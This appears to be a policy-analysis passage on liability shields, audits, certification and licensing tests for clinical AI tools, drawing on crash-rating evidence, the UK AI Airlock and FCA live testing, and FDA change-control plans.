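The case for the RISE Act is that professionals need to know what they are using and developers need to know what they could owe. Sen. Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would still have to verify the output and stand behind their advice. A clinic would benefit from the disclosures, which include the hidden instructions given to the model. However, the bill sets no minimum safety standard. A vendor could disclose an alarming rate of missed referrals and keep its immunity, leaving the patient to sue a doctor who may never have read the disclosures.

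Supporters of independent verification want more than disclosure. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan by Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, to let companies volunteer for certification to a "heightened standard of care" in return for some legal protection. Academics and civil society experts who supported the original bill told California's Senate Judiciary Committee that independent experts could update standards faster than government agencies.

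The committee's staff feared the opposite effect on safety, because certified developers would have little financial reason to look for new dangers and certifiers competing for customers would have reason to lower their standards. The staff also noted in the committee's analysis that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Consumer lawyers said courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, so a careful developer did not need immunity.

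Both sides have a point about incentives. Suppose a vendor could fix the tool's missing referrals for $300,000 and prevent three injuries of $400,000 each. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $1.2 million in harm. But if only one injured patient in five recovers damages, perhaps because nobody notices most omissions, the vendor expects to pay $240,000 and saves money by doing nothing. A certifier that tested for missing referrals could make the vendor fix the problem. But if the certifier missed the fault, immunity would remove the expected $240,000 in damages, and the vendor would have even less reason to look for it.

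No proposal in the table has yet given AI developers immunity. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows the Senate bill in committee, and the bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Ohio's bill dates from December 2025 and was not among the enacted laws in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August. That list includes a Virginia law on verification bodies, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes that the law only orders a study of whether to create them. The Minnesota Legislature has also received a bill to license such bodies.

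Some newer measures require independent checks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, since enacted, that requires annual audits of the largest developers of advanced models. It also describes a draft federal bill that would require audits twice a year by licensed verification bodies. These audits would mainly check how developers manage the risks of their most advanced models, so they might never examine a clinical tool built on one of those models.

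California's new law leaves the man's rights largely intact. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, and the state must announce that its criteria do not endorse any system. Verification bodies may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law creates a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry group warned that they would add to a patchwork of rules.

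The California Chamber of Commerce also warned that an earlier draft of the law could let voluntary standards become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the safeguards of normal rule-making. That could happen if juries came to treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but a lawyer could still ask a vendor why it had not sought an audit. The audits covered by the law assess a company's internal controls for complying with state law, so a vendor could pass one while its tool still missed urgent referrals. California has until 2028 to set the criteria for verification bodies, and a vendor sued before then may have no such audit to show a jury.

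## What a test would need before it could support a licence

To support a licence, a test would have to examine the advice a product gives, which California's audits do not, and its results would have to predict harm to patients. Car safety offers some evidence that test results can predict harm. Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme, crashes new cars in laboratories and awards them up to five stars, and Swedish researchers have repeatedly compared those ratings with injuries on real roads.

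### Stars and injuries

Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety* (2019), analysed 202,360 two-car crashes from police reports and 57,863 injuries from emergency care records. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower, and the risk of death was 40% lower, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

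In an earlier study, Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no score for severe and fatal injuries, but found no significant difference for minor ones. They also warned that the link might be weaker for individual models, so the stars are more useful for comparing groups of cars than for choosing between two models.

The pedestrian ratings have some support too. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* compares one-star and two-star cars in Swedish crashes between 2003 and 2010. The two-star cars had a 17% lower risk of causing permanent impairment, and a 38% lower risk of causing the more severe kinds. Brake assist, which helps drivers stop in an emergency, brought no statistically significant reduction in injuries.

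These results are open to dispute. *Cars that are good performers in tests also protect people* says researchers worried that much of the evidence for one such link came from non-frontal crashes, and that police reports gave too little detail about hospital treatment. Cars with more stars also tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

Crash tests still have advantages over sets of questions. A dummy's sensors measure forces on the head and chest, which injure people directly, whereas a written answer harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. A few kinds of collision account for many serious injuries, while patients' symptoms come in far more combinations than any test could include. A car's structure stays the same after sale. Police and hospitals also record serious injuries, so researchers can find out whether the star ratings were right.

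Carmakers can still build to the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US testing body, repeated its front-corner crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger side as well.

### Nine requirements for a licensing test

A licensing test for the clinic's tool could borrow from car crash ratings and add checks for changes to the tool after sale and for how its performance depends on the user.

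| Requirement | Who would pay | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the intended use, such as advising doctors in adult primary care | Vendor | The tool often works outside that use |
| 2. Test the product as sold, with its usual settings and instructions | Vendor, through a fee to the tester | An ordinary customer's copy gives materially different answers |
| 3. Hide the test cases and renew them | Vendors, through fees, with public money at the start | Somebody leaks the cases, or scores drop sharply on new ones |
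| 4. Set a limit for each serious harm, such as missed urgent referrals | Regulator | The product exceeds any one limit, whatever its average |
| 5. Publish the uncertainty | Tester, out of its fees | The plausible range extends above the limit |
| 6. Check scores against outcomes | Public research funder | Products with better scores do not harm fewer patients |
| 7. Validate locally | Clinic, with help for small ones | The tool exceeds a limit on the clinic's own cases |
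| 8. Monitor use | Vendor for the data, clinic for staff time | Reviewers find too many serious errors, or nobody reviews |
| 9. Let approval expire when the product changes | Vendor | A changed version stays on sale without a retest or an approved plan |

Under the fifth requirement, a test that is too small counts against the vendor. If the limit on missed referrals is 1%, a product with no missed referrals in 100 cases still fails until the tester has run about 300. Failure on the sixth requirement counts against the test instead, and the test should lose its official role.

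A tool must be kept within its intended use, and stating that use in the manual is not enough to do this. Through its AI Airlock programme, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies on difficult questions about AI medical devices. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of TORTUS, a product that writes up medical consultations. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes showed signs of output outside the product's intended purpose. With guardrails, the figure was still 20%.

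Testing the product as sold also means testing its settings. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's discussion paper as calling for tests of the device "as configured and intended to be deployed." Euro NCAP gives some cars two ratings because they earn five stars with automatic emergency braking and four without it, according to Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP*. A clinical tool with a cheap setting and an expensive one would likewise need two results.

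Limits on harm have to cover unnecessary action as well as missed problems. Otherwise a vendor could meet the limit on missed referrals with a system that advises doctors to refer everybody. Innolitics notes that the FDA's paper would count needless escalation as a failure along with missed emergencies.

It is harder to decide how strict the limits should be. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice." The median clinician is a fair standard for a single answer but may be too lenient for a widely used product, because a tool's blind spot affects every clinic that uses it rather than one doctor's patients. Lenz criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should derive the requirements behind their pass marks.

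Financial firms have the same difficulty. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether a system needed 95%. Nobody could answer that without knowing how the errors would affect customers. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (Nassr and Mueller, 2026) adds that many firms also struggle to choose fairness thresholds.

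Checking scores against outcomes would be the largest research task. If the best and worst clinical tools differed as much as five-star and two-star cars do, the treatment failure rate might be 2.0% with the worst tool and 1.56% with the best. Researchers would need about 14,000 patients per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is nearly three times the size of each group in the Penda trial, but a national health service could manage a study that large.

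A national test would not remove the need for a local one. MHRA cautions that a national benchmarking dataset may not substitute for validation where the product will be used. One of its Airlock products, which examines tissue slides for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. Some clinics are less able than others to look for such problems. The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that monitoring should not be overly burdensome, and has pointed to disparities between hospitals, according to the trade publication 24x7. If small clinics had to cover the full cost of local validation, many would probably skip it.

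Monitoring has to cover the doctors as well as the software. Participants in MHRA's workshops expected users to check a reliable product less carefully over time, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch. They suggested tracking how long users spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit. MHRA also warns against alarms that respond to any statistically detectable change. With 100,000 reviewed notes in each period, a rise in trivial errors from 1.0% to 1.2% would be easy to detect but might not matter. At a small clinic, missed referrals could double without the change being statistically detectable.

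### Leaderboards and assurance laboratories

Supporters of public leaderboards often recommend them only as cheap screening. A leaderboard costs the buyer nothing, can add a new model within days and can expose very weak systems, as NOHARM's eightfold spread in severe-error rates shows. Wohnig and colleagues would keep open leaderboards and add a "certificate-grade layer" of supervised tests. Any team could enter by reimbursing the computing costs, so small companies would compete on the same terms as large ones. But that fee would not pay specialists to write new cases, which would need separate funding.

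*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Nigam Shah and colleagues, proposes independent laboratories that would test products for many buyers, so that hospitals could share the work. The FDA is considering a similar role for outside bodies. Arnold & Porter says that role could include maintaining test datasets and doing parts of an assessment.

Other proposals go further. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a possible public-private board that could certify clinical AI and withdraw the certificate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out a plan to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. A system would pass a national exam and a supervised pilot, and state medical boards could then handle oversight and discipline.

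Such bodies would need customers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) recommends that governments set the objectives, provide funding and use their own purchasing to create demand. If a public health service bought only certified tools, vendors would have a strong reason to pay for testing. The health service could also choose the laboratory, so that vendors could not pick the most lenient one. But no laboratory appears to have shown that the clinical AI products it approves cause fewer injuries than other products.

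### Trials under a regulator's eye

The AI Airlock's supporters value it because it lets regulators and companies learn together how the rules work in practice. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and chose seven products from 51 applications. Only three were tested in more than one environment, while the other four took part in simulations. Health Business' *MHRA secures funding to expand AI testing programme* puts funding for the next phase at £1.2 million a year until 2029. At seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 per product, before the companies' own costs.

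The programme has already produced a result that a question set would have missed. TORTUS's guardrail against users who try to manipulate the software with hostile instructions significantly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests. It had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. A separate component that removes invented content worked in both settings. A buyer who had seen only the virtual results would have expected both safeguards to work in real use. Technical experts thought testing should take six to 12 months, longer than the second phase allowed.

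The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme tests AI systems with customers. Its supporters say that many firms abandon promising prototypes because they fear the regulator's reaction. They also say that live tests show how a system performs with real data and behaviour. Most of the 67 responses to the proposal came from firms the authority does not regulate, including consultancies and AI specialists that might gain work from it.

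The FCA (2026) named eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which are testing AI for uses such as supporting investment decisions and detecting money laundering. Testing began in April and should finish by the end of the year. According to Retail Banker International (2026), the trials involve real customers in a controlled setting, so mistakes may harm some of them. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in early 2027, so it is too early to say whether the tested systems treat customers better.

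### Clinical trials before wide use

Clinical trials can show whether people do better when their doctors use the tool, which is what matters most to patients. At the Penda trial's pace, a trial comparing two tools with 14,000 patients each would take most of a year to enrol, and longer to analyse.

Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, objects that requiring evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. It also argues that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Trials are expensive, but some companies run them. Innolitics itself cites Limbic, whose AI therapy product went through a randomised, double-blind evaluation published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

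The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Critics quoted by Penn LDI say companies "define their own benchmarks" and "deploy first while promising to study performance later."

Monitoring can reveal an error sooner if it checks the tool's answers instead of waiting for patients to be harmed. Suppose 500 clinics use a tool that omits the referral for painless bleeding, and each sees one such patient a month. If the first cancer is discovered after ten months, about 5,000 patients will have had the same incomplete advice. If independent doctors reviewed a random 1% of the tool's answers, they would see about five of these cases in the first month.

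### Approving changes in advance

Models can change faster than trials finish, as happened with the Penda trial, and a licence tied to one version could leave doctors with an outdated product. The predetermined change control plans in US device law offer a partial solution, because the maker does not have to apply again for each authorised change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

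1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The vendor of the clinic's tool could, for example, plan to update its library of medical guidelines every month. It would rerun the hidden cases with each update and release it only if missed referrals stayed below 1%.

NHS England explored a more ambitious plan in the AI Airlock for Safe Summarisation, software that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The plan covered changes to the software's instructions, reference data and foundation model. Each kind of change had its own evidence requirements and needed human approval, and a change that missed its thresholds could not go ahead. This suggests that advance approval can cover replacing the model, provided the maker controls when that happens.

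An outside developer may alter a model without telling the device maker, and companies in the Airlock found it hard to tie such changes to any single event. A maker can reduce the problem with a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes. Even then, some changes are too large for a plan to cover. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

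Few makers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. Products outside device regulation, which may include the clinic's tool, cannot use the option. Draft UK rules would limit such plans to devices that already need outside review.

A plan also depends on the quality of its retest. Passing the hidden cases again shows that the new version meets the same limits, but not that patients will do as well as they did in a trial of the old version. It is reasonable to assume they will if the update is a new set of guidelines. But if the update is a new foundation model that words its advice differently, doctors might respond differently too, so the regulator should ask for at least a period of supervised use.

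### What the clinic could have learned before buying

The California clinic most needed to know how often the tool would leave out an urgent referral. A leaderboard would have shown which products did best on average, and perhaps which made the fewest severe errors of all kinds. That information would have helped the clinic avoid the weakest tools, but the tool it bought was already ranked first.

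An assurance laboratory could have tested the version on sale with 300 hidden cases that needed urgent referral. If the tool missed 5% of such cases, the laboratory would have found about 15 misses, and the tool would have failed a 1% limit regardless of its leaderboard rank.

A programme like the AI Airlock might have shown whether doctors notice a missing referral, but with room for seven products, it would probably not have included this one. AI Live Testing accepts only uses in finance, so it could have helped a bank with a similar decision but not a clinic.

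A clinical trial might have wrongly reassured the clinic. The Penda trial counted treatment failures within 14 days, but the man's cancer went undetected for ten months. A trial of his doctor's tool that used the same measure could have ended well before anyone discovered the harm.

The clinic could also have tested the tool on the records of 30 past patients who had needed urgent referral, typing in the symptoms as each patient first described them. The clinic would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss if the tool missed one such case in ten, but only a 26% chance if it missed one in 100. But if the tool regularly mishandled painless bleeding, a single past patient with that symptom would probably have revealed it.
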